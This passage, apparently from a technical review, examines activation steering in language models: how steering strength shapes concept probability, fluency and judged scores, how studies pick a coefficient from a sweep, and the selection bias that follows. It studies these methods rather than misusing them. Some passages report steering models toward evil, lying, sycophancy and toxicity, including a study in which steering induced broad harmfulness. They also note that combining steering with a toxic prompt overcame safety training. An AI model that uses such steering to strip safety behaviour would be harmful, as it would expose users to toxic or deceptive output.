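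Later layers can't undo this because they receive rescaled inputs, so what they add to the residual stream stays bounded while αv keeps growing. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that when steering adds v at every token position, the next-token probabilities approach a limit that depends only on v as α grows. At that limit, the model gives the same probabilities for any prompt, so raising α further has almost no effect and the loss levels off.

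### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested models ranging from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to versions of Qwen 3, Llama 2 and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They steered the models toward 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics.

To test the predictions about single tokens, the researchers took the eight most probable next tokens at α = 200 and traced each one's probability back through smaller strengths. Most had peaked and declined, even though this selection favors tokens that steering promotes, and a few had risen throughout. The theory predicts both patterns. However, the tokens that finally dominated had the most extreme M only with steering at the last layer. M is therefore a poor guide to which tokens will dominate when researchers steer the middle layers, as they usually do.

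The loss also followed the theory. In all the models, the loss on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around α = 0 and leveled off at large strengths. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell as steering toward evil grew stronger.

Concept probability was less regular. At each strength, the steered model wrote 32 completions for each of 12 prompts, and Gemma 3 12B judged whether the concept was present. The paper's appendix describes the predicted S-shape as "more often true than false". The curves were cleaner for joy than for lying, erratic when steering at early layers, and less consistent for Llama 2 than for the other models.

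Some of the departures come from the steered text. For certain concepts and layers, a punctuation mark became the most probable token over part of the strength range, so the text degenerated and concept words became rarer. Other departures come from the judge, as when the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B toward evil and the curve rose, dipped and rose again. Much of the early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge wrongly scored as evil. A more precise judge prompt with examples of near misses removed most of this false rise. Three instruction-tuned judge models otherwise gave similar curves, while a small base model gave unreliable ones.

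These tests are better evidence about topics and moods than about behaviors such as deception. The original judge prompt counted any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense, so a text could count as lying without containing a lie. At α = 200, the dominant words for evil include "murderous" and "terror", which fit the concept, while those for lying include "thieves", "truth" and "spiritual".

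### What sweeps of whole answers find

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 toward 50 behaviors, using coefficients from 1 to 20. The behaviors included personality traits, deception, formatting habits, stock characters such as pirates, and public figures such as Marie Curie. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the target behavior, coherence, and relevance to the question.

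Trait scores rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then declined, a pattern the study calls an inverted U. Coherence and relevance fell throughout, approaching zero at large coefficients. Personality traits and misaligned behaviors such as deception began to decline at smaller coefficients than stock characters did. A minority of behaviors, mostly related to formatting, benefited from stronger steering.

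The finding that optima differ is better supported than any ranking of the categories. Bas and Novak say that stock characters reached higher peaks than personality traits in the sweep, but in their comparison with prompting, personality traits average 90.8 under steering and stock characters 67.1. They do not reconcile the two results. They also excluded refusals and answers for which GPT-4.1 gave no clear number. If broken answers were harder to score, the averages at high coefficients cover only the more readable ones, and the true decline may be steeper.

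The peak also depended on how many examples the vector was built from. In the case Bas and Novak plot, a vegan persona, vectors built from few examples peaked at lower coefficients than vectors built from many. They suggest that more examples reduce noise in the direction, which allows stronger steering. But they also report that the raw difference between positive and negative examples shrank as the sample grew, so vectors built from many examples may tolerate higher coefficients partly because they are shorter.

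*PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark of ways to combine token activations into one vector, used a classifier to measure how often each concept appeared at each steering strength. The curve rose steadily for narrative style, flattened early for bureaucratic style and frustration, and was fragile or changed direction for contrast, numerical precision and film-review sentiment. AxBench's curves also differ between layers, so even a single concept may not have one typical curve.

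### How text quality falls in summaries

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, measured quality in more detail. They steered the summaries of thirteen models, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability. Their coefficients ran from −5 to 5 and multiplied a raw difference in means. To check their automatic measures, they also had a language model rate 250 summaries at each strength from 0 to 1. The ratings for readability steering, where positive values make the text simpler, were:

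| α | Simplicity | Fluency | Faithfulness to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| −0.5 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Simplicity peaks at a strength of 0.5, so stronger steering in that direction only lowers quality. Making the text more complex takes more strength. A strength of −0.5 increases complexity somewhat, while −1 increases it much more with little loss of quality. The same vector can therefore need different magnitudes in its two directions, partly because the unsteered summaries were already fairly simple.

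Fluency barely changes at first and then drops sharply, losing 0.05 between strengths 0 and 1 and 0.53 between 0 and 2. The loss at 2 is about ten times the loss at 1, whereas a loss proportional to α² would be only four times as large. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns cross-entropy at small strengths, but it means extrapolating from mild steering could badly underestimate the loss of fluency.

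As steering strength rose, the models first invented facts that suited the steering, then repeated words associated with the target. One article reported that the airline Finnair had faced criticism on social media over its statements about flying in Ukrainian airspace. Steered toward positive sentiment at strength 1.5, Llama 1B wrote that the airline "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". The sentence is fluent, so a fluency score would not detect the error. Sentiment steering produced more such inventions than readability steering. Larger models stayed coherent and faithful at strengths that badly damaged the output of smaller ones.

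Topic scores rose as the coefficient increased to 2 but were lower at 5, where the text had degraded. The study tested no coefficients between 2 and 5, so the scores may peak well above 2.

### Why a concept score can fall while the concept's probability rises

The inverted U is compatible with the theorem that steering always makes the target concept more probable, because the theorem concerns the next token, whereas a judge scores the whole answer. A model that assigns nearly all its probability to joyful words may write "joy" over and over. Its concept probability is close to 1, but a judge who wants an answer that expresses joy may give it a low score.

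A small calculation shows how the two can coexist. Take the concept probabilities from the three-token example, and suppose that the judge gives no credit to unreadable answers. The readable shares below are invented:

| α | Concept probability | Share of readable answers | Judged concept score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

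The judged score peaks at 2 even though the concept probability never falls. A judge who ignored readability would prefer 3.

Papers differ in how they instruct judges to treat broken answers. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* tells its concept judge to disregard grammar, coherence and fluency. Fan and colleagues tell theirs to label an answer as over-steered if it is full of the requested emojis but ignores the question. As strength rises and answers break down, scores for the same answers can therefore stay high under the first prompt but fall under the second.

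In several sweeps, the judged score and the quality of the text fall together. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), the text stayed fluent up to about 40% of the strength range, where the concept appeared most often, and fluency collapsed beyond that. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used 313 harmful requests to test whether steering can make a model broadly harmful. In Qwen3.5-27B, only 63 answers passed a coherence check at α = 3, and only 4 at α = 5. The study therefore distinguishes low misalignment scores under weak steering, where the text is still coherent, from low scores under strong steering, where the model no longer gives proper answers. A researcher who saw only the misalignment score could mistake the second case for safe behavior.

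*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem in this part of the work by measuring the probabilities of prewritten answers instead of judging generated text. Each question has two answers, one that shows the concept and one that shows its opposite, and the steered model assigns a probability to each. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities measures the model's preference for the concept. Their sum serves as a measure of *utility*, the ability to give a sensible answer.

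On Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, preference rose linearly at small strengths, then leveled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and declined in both directions. The linear rise agrees with *Belief Dynamics*, and normalization would also explain the leveling off, since the ratio can't change once the next-token probabilities have settled. The utility measure is rough because it would also fall if the model shifted to a different but equally good answer.

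Xu and colleagues propose another explanation, in which a model's normal activations lie near a curved surface and later layers handle an activation less reliably the farther steering pushes it from that surface. Equations based on this idea fit the measured curves closely, with R² above 0.95 in most settings (1 would be a perfect fit). This is modest support and doesn't show that the surface exists, because the equation for preference has up to nine adjustable numbers and could fit many smooth curves.

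### What the shapes imply for choosing α

In theory, mild steering can make a concept more likely with little increase in loss, because near α = 0 the concept's probability rises in proportion to α and the loss only in proportion to α². In the three-token example, raising α from 0.1 to 1 multiplies the gain in probability by about 14 (from 0.025 to 0.36) and the increase in loss by more than 100 (from 0.002 to 0.29). However, a small gain in probability may not show in the output, because words that are still improbable rarely appear in a sample.

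Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose choosing the strength in two steps:

1. Find the largest strength before the model clearly degenerates, meaning that a few tokens take most of the probability or the output stops depending on the prompt. Search only between zero and this limit.
2. Within that range, choose the strength with the most concept presence that stays within a quality budget, such as a maximum increase in cross-entropy.

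The first step can take little compute, because both signs of degeneration are visible in the next-token probabilities for a handful of prompts, without generating or judging full answers. The second step depends on how the researcher measures concept presence. If the measure is the model's probability for the concept, it always rises with α under the theory, so the best value is the largest strength the budget allows. If the measure is a judge's score, the best value may be well below that limit.

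The theory doesn't specify how large the budget should be. Cross-entropy on web text also misses some kinds of damage. It would not reveal, for example, that a summary had turned criticism of an airline into praise, so a researcher who steers summaries also needs to check their faithfulness.

The theorems also predict the shapes of the curves but not where they peak. In a real model, a peak's position depends on the prompt, the concept, the layer and the vector, and simple properties of the vector may not be enough to predict it. Across 50 behaviors, Bas and Novak found essentially no correlation (−0.05) between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how well steering worked. The paper that presents the theorems proves them only for difference-in-means vectors and leaves other kinds, such as sparse-autoencoder directions, to future work.

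When the curve is irregular, a search that raises α until the score first drops can stop too early, as it would have at the false early spike in the curve for evil. Testing a few larger values after the first drop guards against this, and reading some of the outputs shows whether the judge is scoring the intended behavior.

For some behaviors, there may be no strength that produces the behavior without substantially reducing quality. In the summarization study, steering Llama 8B toward toxicity had no visible effect below a coefficient of 2, but quality dropped substantially above 1. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which taught the model to avoid toxic text. Any reasonable limit on quality loss would therefore restrict steering to strengths with no noticeable effect, and testing more closely spaced strengths would not help. In Llama 3B, combining steering with a prompt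 that asked for toxic language strongly increased toxicity at moderate strengths.

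## Rules for picking one value from a sweep

Studies use different rules to pick one coefficient from a sweep, and *What Can We Actually Steer?* reports that systematic guidance on the choice is limited. The invented sweep below shows how much the rule matters. All scores run from 0 to 2, and the last row gives the average concept score for random vectors of the same length.

| α | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
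|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept, C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Fluency, Q | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Harmonic mean of C and Q | 0.19 | 0.91 | 1.37 | 1.45 | 1.09 | 0.48 |
| Concept with random vectors, R | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Six rules applied to these numbers give five different answers:

| Rule | Formula | Selected α |
|---|---|---|
| Highest concept score | largest C | 4 |
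| Highest combined score | largest 2CQ / (C + Q) | 3 |
| Highest concept score above a quality gate | largest C with Q ≥ 1.7 | 2 |
| Smallest strength that reaches a target | smallest α with C ≥ 0.5 | 1 |
| Closest match to an outside target | smallest distance between C and 1.2 | 5 |
| Largest distance from random vectors | largest C − R | 3 |

### Highest concept score

Choosing the α with the highest concept score ignores how much fluency is lost for the last small gain in concept. In the invented sweep, going from α = 3 to α = 4 raises the concept score by 0.2 and lowers fluency by 0.6. The rule is riskiest when the judge disregards readability.

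Using the concept score alone makes more sense for exploring a model than for choosing a final setting. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used only that score to find which layers respond to steering at all, testing coefficients of 1, 2 and 3 at every fifth layer. It used a different score to search for the best operating point.

*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) uses a version of the rule for vectors that work in both directions. It sweeps strengths from −1 to 1 at each layer and picks the layer with the largest gap between the highest and lowest behavior scores. It then runs a finer sweep at that layer to look for a larger gap. The study discards any setting at which the model completes fewer than 80% of its tasks. This excludes settings where the model has stopped following instructions, but not those where it follows them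 in worse prose.

Benchmarks often apply the rule separately to each task, as *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* does for its baselines. Moderate strengths helped some of these baselines on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, while larger strengths could hurt on UltraFeedback. A method's two reported scores can therefore come from different strengths, and a user who has to pick one strength may not get both scores.

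### Highest combined score

A combined score takes the cost into account, but it also fixes how much quality a gain in concept is worth. For the harmonic mean, the rate follows from its two derivatives:

value of one point of C, in points of Q = (Q / C)²

At α = 2 in the invented sweep, this rate is (1.8 / 1.1)², or about 2.7, so a small gain in concept makes up for a loss of fluency 2.7 times as large. The rate is 0.9 at α = 3 and 0.2 at α = 4. The harmonic mean gives more weight to whichever score is lower. That is a sensible default, but a company that steers a customer-service model may value fluency far more than these rates imply.

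Adding another quality score changes the rates at which concept trades off against quality. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of three grades, for concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. Suppose relevance in the invented sweep equaled fluency at every strength. The harmonic mean would be 1.49 at α = 2 and 1.43 at α = 3, so the best α would drop from 3 to 2 even though the relevance score adds no new information.

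A higher combined score can also hide a loss on one of its parts. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) trained a steering method to imitate a prompt's effect on the model's activations, with a different strength at each token. On AxBench concepts in Gemma-2-2B, their best version scored 0.871, compared with 0.731 for prompting. They split the score into its parts and found that the gain came from expressing the concepts more strongly, while the answers became noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

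Robertson and colleagues treat the choice as a search for the layer ℓ and coefficient α with the highest utility:

(ℓ\*, α\*) = argmax U(ℓ, α)

Here argmax means the layer and coefficient that make the utility U largest, where U runs from 0 to 100. The search allowed 50 trials per concept, over all layers and nine coefficients from 0.5 to 4.5, and an algorithm chose each new trial based on the results so far. Some concepts had a broad peak, where many nearby settings worked about as well, while others had a narrow peak, where a small change in layer or coefficient sharply lowered the utility. The formula picks the highest score regardless of how wide its peak is, but a narrow peak is a worse choice for actual use, and a single high score surrounded by low ones is more likely to be luck. A researcher can guard against this by choosing a value whose neighbors also score well.

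The best score found also depends on how many trials the search runs. Robertson and colleagues measured how much a concept's direction varied from one question to another. Concepts with more variation tended to take more trials to get within 5% of their best utility (correlation 0.44) and to end with lower utility (correlation −0.46). A low score after a short search may therefore be due to a poor vector or too few trials.

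The harmonic mean cannot rank strengths that all score zero. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) used a harmonic-mean score to select a strength for each of 50 AxBench concepts from a grid in steps of 0.1. For contrastive activation addition on Llama-3.1-8B, the selected strength was 0.1 for 16 of the 50 concepts. Some of these may be real optima, but a program that keeps the first of several tied values would also select 0.1 when every strength scores zero. A table of selected strengths is therefore hard to interpret without the scores beside it.

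### Highest concept score above a quality gate

A *quality gate* removes every coefficient whose quality is too low and then takes the highest concept score among the rest:

α\* = argmax C(α), subject to Q(α) ≥ q

The chosen coefficient depends heavily on the threshold q. In the invented sweep, thresholds of 1.9, 1.7, 1.4 and 0.8 give coefficients of 1, 2, 3 and 4.

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* used a gate to tune 36 vectors for writing styles such as bullet points, sarcasm and rhyme, on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4.1-mini graded trait expression and coherence from 0 to 100. The search had two stages:

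1. Try coefficients 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 at layers 16 and 20, with five random questions per setting. Among settings with an average coherence of at least 75, keep the one with the strongest trait.
2. At that layer, try values in steps of 0.1 from 0.5 below that coefficient to 0.5 above it, and choose again by the same rule.

This takes at most 20 different settings per vector, while a grid in steps of 0.1 from 1 to 5 at both layers would take 82. The study set the threshold at 75, higher than the 50 common in earlier work, to exclude repetitive or incoherent text.

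An average can pass the gate even when some of the answers are broken. For example, four answers with a coherence of 90 and one with 15 average 75. Five questions are also a small sample for distinguishing coefficients that differ by 0.1. Even after tuning, some vectors produced incoherent text on the same kind of questions, more often on Qwen, while others barely expressed the trait, more often on Llama. Some settings may have passed the gate by luck, and some traits may have had no good setting.

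A gate also tends to select a strength close to the limit, which leaves little margin for anything else that lowers coherence. When the study added two separately tuned vectors at their full coefficients, average coherence fell to between 37 and 56, depending on the model and the method of combining the vectors.

#### A gate with two limits

Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Locus*, set limits on two kinds of damage. Their method, LocUS, steers only a few *attention heads*, the units that make up the attention part of a layer, and only along directions linked to words typical of the behavior. They used it to reduce toxicity, positive sentiment and sycophancy, so a lower target score T is better. They chose the coefficient by

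α\* = argmin T(α), subject to PPL(α) ≤ 2 · PPL(0) and MMLU(α) ≥ 0.99 · MMLU(0)

PPL is perplexity on the openings of Wikipedia articles, and α = 0 means no steering. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity of 8.5 and an MMLU accuracy of 0.649, so the limits were roughly 17 for perplexity and 0.643 for accuracy. The grid had ten values of α from 0.25 to 4.

The perplexity limit is much looser than the accuracy limit, since it allows perplexity to double while accuracy may fall by only 1%. This matters because LocUS mostly reduces fluency. On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it cut the sycophancy score from 57.0 to 14.9 but raised perplexity from 10.7 to 20.4, close to the limit. Ordinary difference-in-means steering cut the score only to 41.5, but its perplexity was 11.4. Tallini and colleagues therefore compared the two methods at different levels of fluency.

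In one case the perplexity limit probably decided which method won. On film reviews in Llama-3.1-8B, LocUS lowered the share of positive continuations to 0.119, while a simpler version that selects heads but doesn't restrict the directions lowered it to 0.070. Tallini and colleagues explain that the next coefficient on the grid would have taken LocUS over the limit. LocUS stopped at a coefficient of 1.5, with a perplexity of 13.6, and the simpler version stopped at 2, with a perplexity of 16.1. A looser limit, or a grid with values between 1.5 and 2, might have changed the order.

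In another case, the grid limited the steering strength. For sycophancy in the 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the strength chosen for difference-in-means steering was 4, the largest value on the grid. Perplexity rose only from 5.8 to 6.0, and MMLU did not fall. Difference-in-means steering scored 58.2 and LocUS scored 54.4. The gate would have allowed much stronger steering, so difference-in-means might have caught up with LocUS on a grid with larger values.

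The gate also seems not to have been applied to at least one baseline. Inference-time intervention, an older method that steers attention heads chosen by probes, has an MMLU accuracy of 0.614 in the film-review results for Llama, about 5% below the unsteered model. The gate uses validation questions, whereas the table reports results on test questions, but that difference is unlikely to explain so large a drop. Here the exception helped the baseline, which still scored worse than LocUS.

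#### The largest strength that passes

Some studies skip the concept score and take the largest strength that passes a quality check. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* starts at α = 15 for each validation sample, lowers α by one until the output stops repeating itself, and then averages the values over all samples. This needs no concept judge, but the average can be too strong for some samples. If the value is 15 for one sample and 5 for another, the average of 10 will probably make the second output repetitive. The rule also relies on the behavior always increasing with strength. In the invented sweep, a fluency floor of 0.3 would give α = 5, where the concept score is lower than at α = 4.

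*In-Distribution Steering* (2025) puts the gate on the activations, so it can find α without generating or grading any text. For each token, it takes the largest α that keeps the steered activation close to those of texts that show the behavior. It measures closeness by the *Mahalanobis distance*, which counts a step as long if the texts vary little in that direction and as short if they vary a lot. The squared distance is a quadratic in α:

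d²(α) = aα² + 2bα + c

Here a, b and c depend on the activation, the steering vector, and the center and spread of the texts. Setting d² equal to the limit ε² gives

α\* = (−b + √(b² − a(c − ε²))) / a

If the number under the root is negative, no strength brings the activation within the limit, so the method uses the α that comes closest, −b/a. The threshold is now ε, which is harder to interpret than a coherence of 75. An activation within the usual range can also still produce poor text.

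### How the gate changes a comparison

Xenos and colleagues tested how changing the quality thresholds used to select a steering strength affects a ranking of methods. Their own method, contrastive covariance steering (CCS), starts from the difference between the target's average activation and the average over all classes. It keeps only the part that lies along directions in which the target varies more than the other classes do. They compared it with six other methods on three models, steering toward seven emotions and five personality traits. For each target, they considered only strengths that scored above 85 out of 100 on both fluency and adherence to the prompt, and took the highest effectiveness among them. They then repeated the selection with other thresholds.

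The results are given as percent increases over the unsteered model because the three models start at different levels. If an unsteered model scores 20 for anger and steering raises this to 60, the increase is 200%. If a stricter gate limits the steered score to 45, the increase is 125%, which is 75 percentage points lower, although the judge's score has fallen by 15 points. Unsteered emotion scores were between 16.5 and 23.2, so a loss of 90 percentage points means a drop of roughly 18 points on the judge's scale. Unsteered personality scores were already above 60, so the same drop in the judge's score changes the percent increase much less.

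| Method | Emotion, gate 75 | Gate 85 | Gate 90 | Personality, gate 75 | Gate 85 | Gate 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | +340 | +321 | +276 | +33 | +29 | +17 |
| PCA | +292 | +249 | +201 | +23 | +20 | +14 |
| RepE | +276 | +229 | +189 | +14 | +11 | +14 |
| CAA | +274 | +236 | +180 | +22 | +18 | +18 |
| Linear-AcT | +161 | +161 | +158 | +24 | +24 | +25 |
| SEA | +6 | +6 | +6 | +1 | +1 | +3 |

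CAA is contrastive activation addition, and PCA steers along the directions in which the target's own examples vary most. RepE also adds a single vector, while Linear-AcT and SEA transform the activations instead.

On emotions, tightening the gate from 75 to 90 lowered scores by 91 points for PCA, 94 for CAA and 64 for CCS. SEA lost no points, because it had hardly changed the text. A method that loses few points under a strict gate may be either very clean or very weak. CCS stayed first throughout, but its lead over PCA grew from 48 points to 75, so the choice of gate affects how large the improvement looks. Below those two, RepE was slightly ahead of CAA at 75, behind it at 85 and ahead again at 90.

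On personality traits, the top method changed with the gate. CCS led by 5 points at a gate of 85, and Linear-AcT led by 8 at a gate of 90. However, on Gemma, Linear-AcT had no strength that passed the stricter gate for one of the five traits, so its average there covers only four, while CCS passed on all five. Dropping a trait also explains why some methods score higher under a stricter gate, which could not happen if the set of targets stayed the same.

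Missing targets became a bigger problem on AxBench. Xenos and colleagues normally score it without a gate, but they applied one afterwards and kept only the concepts that passed for every method and model. CCS led the next-best method by 206 points without a gate, by 46 with a gate of 1.5 out of 2, and by 4 with a gate of 1.6. Only 32 of the 50 concepts remained at 1.5 and 11 at 1.6, so it is hard to tell how much the lead shrank because of the gate and how much because the concepts changed. None remained at 1.7, the same share of the scale as 85 out of 100.

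The order in which a study selects and averages can also reverse a ranking. When Xenos and colleagues plotted average effectiveness against quality for emotions, the curve for PCA was well below the one for CAA. In the table, PCA is above CAA. The curves average all emotions at one strength, while the table uses the best strength for each emotion, and PCA's best strength varies more between emotions. A small invented example shows the effect:

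| | Anger | Fear | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, α = 0.4 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Method A, α = 0.7 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Method B, α = 0.4 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| Method B, α = 0.7 | 30 | 70 | 50 |

Method A beats method B by 60 to 50 when both emotions use the same strength, but loses by 60 to 70 when each emotion has its own.

Heyman and Vandeputte avoid part of the problem by comparing methods at the same quality. They use binary search to find coefficients whose coherence is close to a chosen level, then interpolate between the nearest results above and below that level. In the invented sweep, a fluency of 1.7 lies a quarter of the way from α = 2 to α = 3, so the interpolated concept score is 1.2. The ordinary gate would give 1.1 only because the grid has no value between 2 and 3. The interpolated score is an estimate for an untested setting, and it assumes that both scores change smoothly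 between the tested values.

Even then, the chosen coherence level can change which method scores higher. Heyman and Vandeputte steered Qwen2.5-7B toward evil, sycophancy and hallucination. At a coherence of 80, an ordinary difference-in-means vector had an average trait score of 74.8, while prompting scored 71.6. But the prompted answers had a coherence above 80. When steering had to match that coherence, its score fell to 34.8. Using only the threshold of 80 could therefore make steering look stronger than prompting, although it has less than half the effect at equal coherence.

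### Smallest strength that reaches a target

Sometimes a certain amount of the behavior is enough, and anything beyond it only adds risk. The rule is then

α\* = min{α ≥ 0 : C(α) ≥ τ}

where τ is the target. Khan and colleagues used this rule to measure how much strength a feature needs.

The best theoretical argument for picking the smallest sufficient strength comes from image generation. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) steers an image model by making images with a high reward score more probable, and uses the smallest strength at which the average reward reaches a target. The average reward never falls as strength rises, so every larger strength would meet the target too. The paper proves that, of all distributions that reach the target, the one produced by the smallest strength is closest to the original in KL divergence, a standard measure of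 how much two probability distributions differ.

The same argument works in the simplified language model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, where steering multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM) before rescaling. If the target is an average value of M, the smallest α that reaches it changes the next-token probabilities as little as possible. In a real transformer, later layers transform the added vector in complicated ways, so this is no longer guaranteed.

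The rule also doesn't check quality. In the invented sweep, a target of 1.6 gives α = 4, where fluency is only 0.8, and a target of 1.8 gives no answer. The preference-alignment search adds a quality condition, stopping at the first setting it tries with a trait score of at least 90 and a coherence of at least 75. It finds the smallest coefficient that meets both conditions only if it tries coefficients in increasing order. Stopping at the first success also favors lucky results, because with five questions per setting, one good batch of answers is enough to end the search.

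### Matching an outside target or beating random vectors

When the aim is to resemble something outside the model, as with *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* and its survey respondents, more of the behavior isn't always better. The rule is to minimize the distance between the model's measurements m(α) and the target t:

α\* = argmin ‖m(α) − t‖

Picking the strength whose scores are closest to those of human-written texts can go wrong when different strengths give the same score. Suppose that human-written texts have a concept score of 1.2. In the invented sweep, the closest match is α = 5, where the concept score has fallen to exactly 1.2 and the text is nearly unreadable. If the distance also includes fluency, and human-written texts have a fluency of 1.9, the closest match is α = 2.

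*Playing Devil's Advocate* compares its steering vectors with random vectors, which addresses a different concern, that any sufficiently large push might change the output. But different random vectors can have different effects. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction at the highest strength lowered the rate of the target category by 7.8 percentage points compared with no steering. Steering toward the category therefore raised its rate by 33.9 points relative to the random direction, but by only about 26 relative to no steering. Averaging over many random vectors makes the baseline more stable.

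The random vectors also need the same length as the real one, and tuning them separately makes the test harder to pass. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) searched for the best layer, strength and position for both random vectors and its language vectors. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the language vectors were ahead by only 0.19 to 1.29 points, which the study attributes partly to this search. With gaps this small, noise could easily determine which strength looks best. The rule also ignores text quality, so it needs a quality check when strong steering damages the text.

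### Combined scores or gates

A combined score implicitly sets how much quality can be traded for a stronger behavior, while a gate implicitly sets a minimum quality. The gate is easier to explain, because a reader who has seen a few answers with a coherence of 75 can understand "coherence of at least 75". But it treats all quality above the threshold as equally good and all quality below it as worthless. With a threshold of 75, it rejects a coefficient with a coherence of 74.9, however strong its effect, but doesn't penalize a drop from 95 to 76.

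Gates are also more sensitive than the harmonic mean to how strict the judge is. Xenos and colleagues had 23 people rate the fluency of 296 AxBench answers. People gave 77% of the answers the top score of 2, while the language-model judge gave 59% a score of 1, and the human ratings were 0.33 points higher on average. If we add 0.33 to every fluency score in the invented sweep, up to the maximum of 2, α = 3 passes a gate of 1.7, and the selected value rises from 2 to 3. The harmonic mean still selects 3. The five conditions that people rated (four steering methods and no steering) also ranked in the same order under human and automatic combined scores.

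A gate is better when a researcher knows the lowest quality the application can accept, as with a product that must not lose more than a point of accuracy. For a benchmark with hundreds of concepts, a combined score has the advantage of giving every concept a number. A gate shrinks the set of concepts, which Xenos and colleagues give as a reason not to gate AxBench. Readers can check the hidden choice in a combined score if the paper also reports the concept and quality scores separately. For a gate, they can check it if the paper repeats the selection at a few thresholds, such as capability losses of 1, 3 and 5 points, and states how many concepts pass at each.

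## Choosing the coefficient on data kept apart from the test

Every rule for picking a coefficient uses measured scores, which depend partly on chance. A coefficient can score highest in a sweep because it steers well or because it happens to suit the prompts in the sweep, so the highest score tends to overstate how well the coefficient will steer on other prompts. Statisticians call this inflation *selection bias*, or the winner's curse. The usual protection is to choose the coefficient on one set of prompts, the *selection data*, and report its score on another, the *test data*.

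### Why the best score in a sweep is too high

Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2026) illustrates the problem with archers. Each archer takes a single shot, and the one with the best shot is sent to a competition. Any weak archer has a small chance of hitting the bullseye, and in a large group of them one probably will. In a sweep, the coefficients are the archers and the prompts are their trial shots.

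The size of the bias is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a sweep tries 14 strengths, or factors, that all steer equally well, with a true average score of 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 2. A judge scores each factor on five prompts, and the scores vary from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.6. The average for each factor then has a standard error of

0.6 / √5 ≈ 0.27

Some averages land above 1.0 and some below, and the researcher keeps the highest. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the highest of 14 lies on average 1.70 standard errors above the true value. The winner therefore looks about

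1.70 × 0.27 ≈ 0.46

too high, and the study would report 1.46 for a method worth 1.0.

On five fresh prompts, the same factor scores 1.0 on average, because those prompts were not used to choose it. The score from a single test can be off by about 0.27, but it is as likely to be too low as too high.

The upward bias doesn't depend on the normal distribution. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomized experiments, derives it from Jensen's inequality:

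E[max(x₁, x₂)] ≥ max(E[x₁], E[x₂])

Here x₁ and x₂ are the measured averages of two options, and E is the expected value. On average, the larger of these two noisy measurements is at least as high as the better option's true average.

### What makes the bias larger or smaller

With equally good factors, the bias is

bias = κ · (s / √n) · √(1 − ρ)

Here s is the standard deviation from prompt to prompt, n is the number of prompts, and κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are factors. It is 0.56 for two factors, 1.16 for five, 1.70 for 14 and 1.87 for 20. The last term, ρ, is the correlation between the errors of different factors. With s = 0.6, the formula gives:

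| Factors | Prompts | Correlation ρ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 5 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 14 | 20 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 14 | 50 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 14 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 14 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.31 |

Using four times as many prompts halves the bias. Cutting the grid from 14 factors to five reduces it less and may remove the best factor.

Real sweeps have correlated errors because every factor is tested on the same prompts. An easy prompt raises all the scores together, so it doesn't change which factor wins. Neighboring factors also tend to produce similar text, so their errors are more correlated than those of distant factors. Seldin similarly argues that the variety of candidate prediction rules matters more than their number. Testing a factor of 1.1 as well as 1.0 and 1.2 therefore adds little bias, but testing a second layer or another kind of vector can add more.

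The bias also shrinks when some factors really are better than others. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studies systems that repeatedly keep the best of several proposed changes, gives the formula

bias = (1 − h²) · σ · κ

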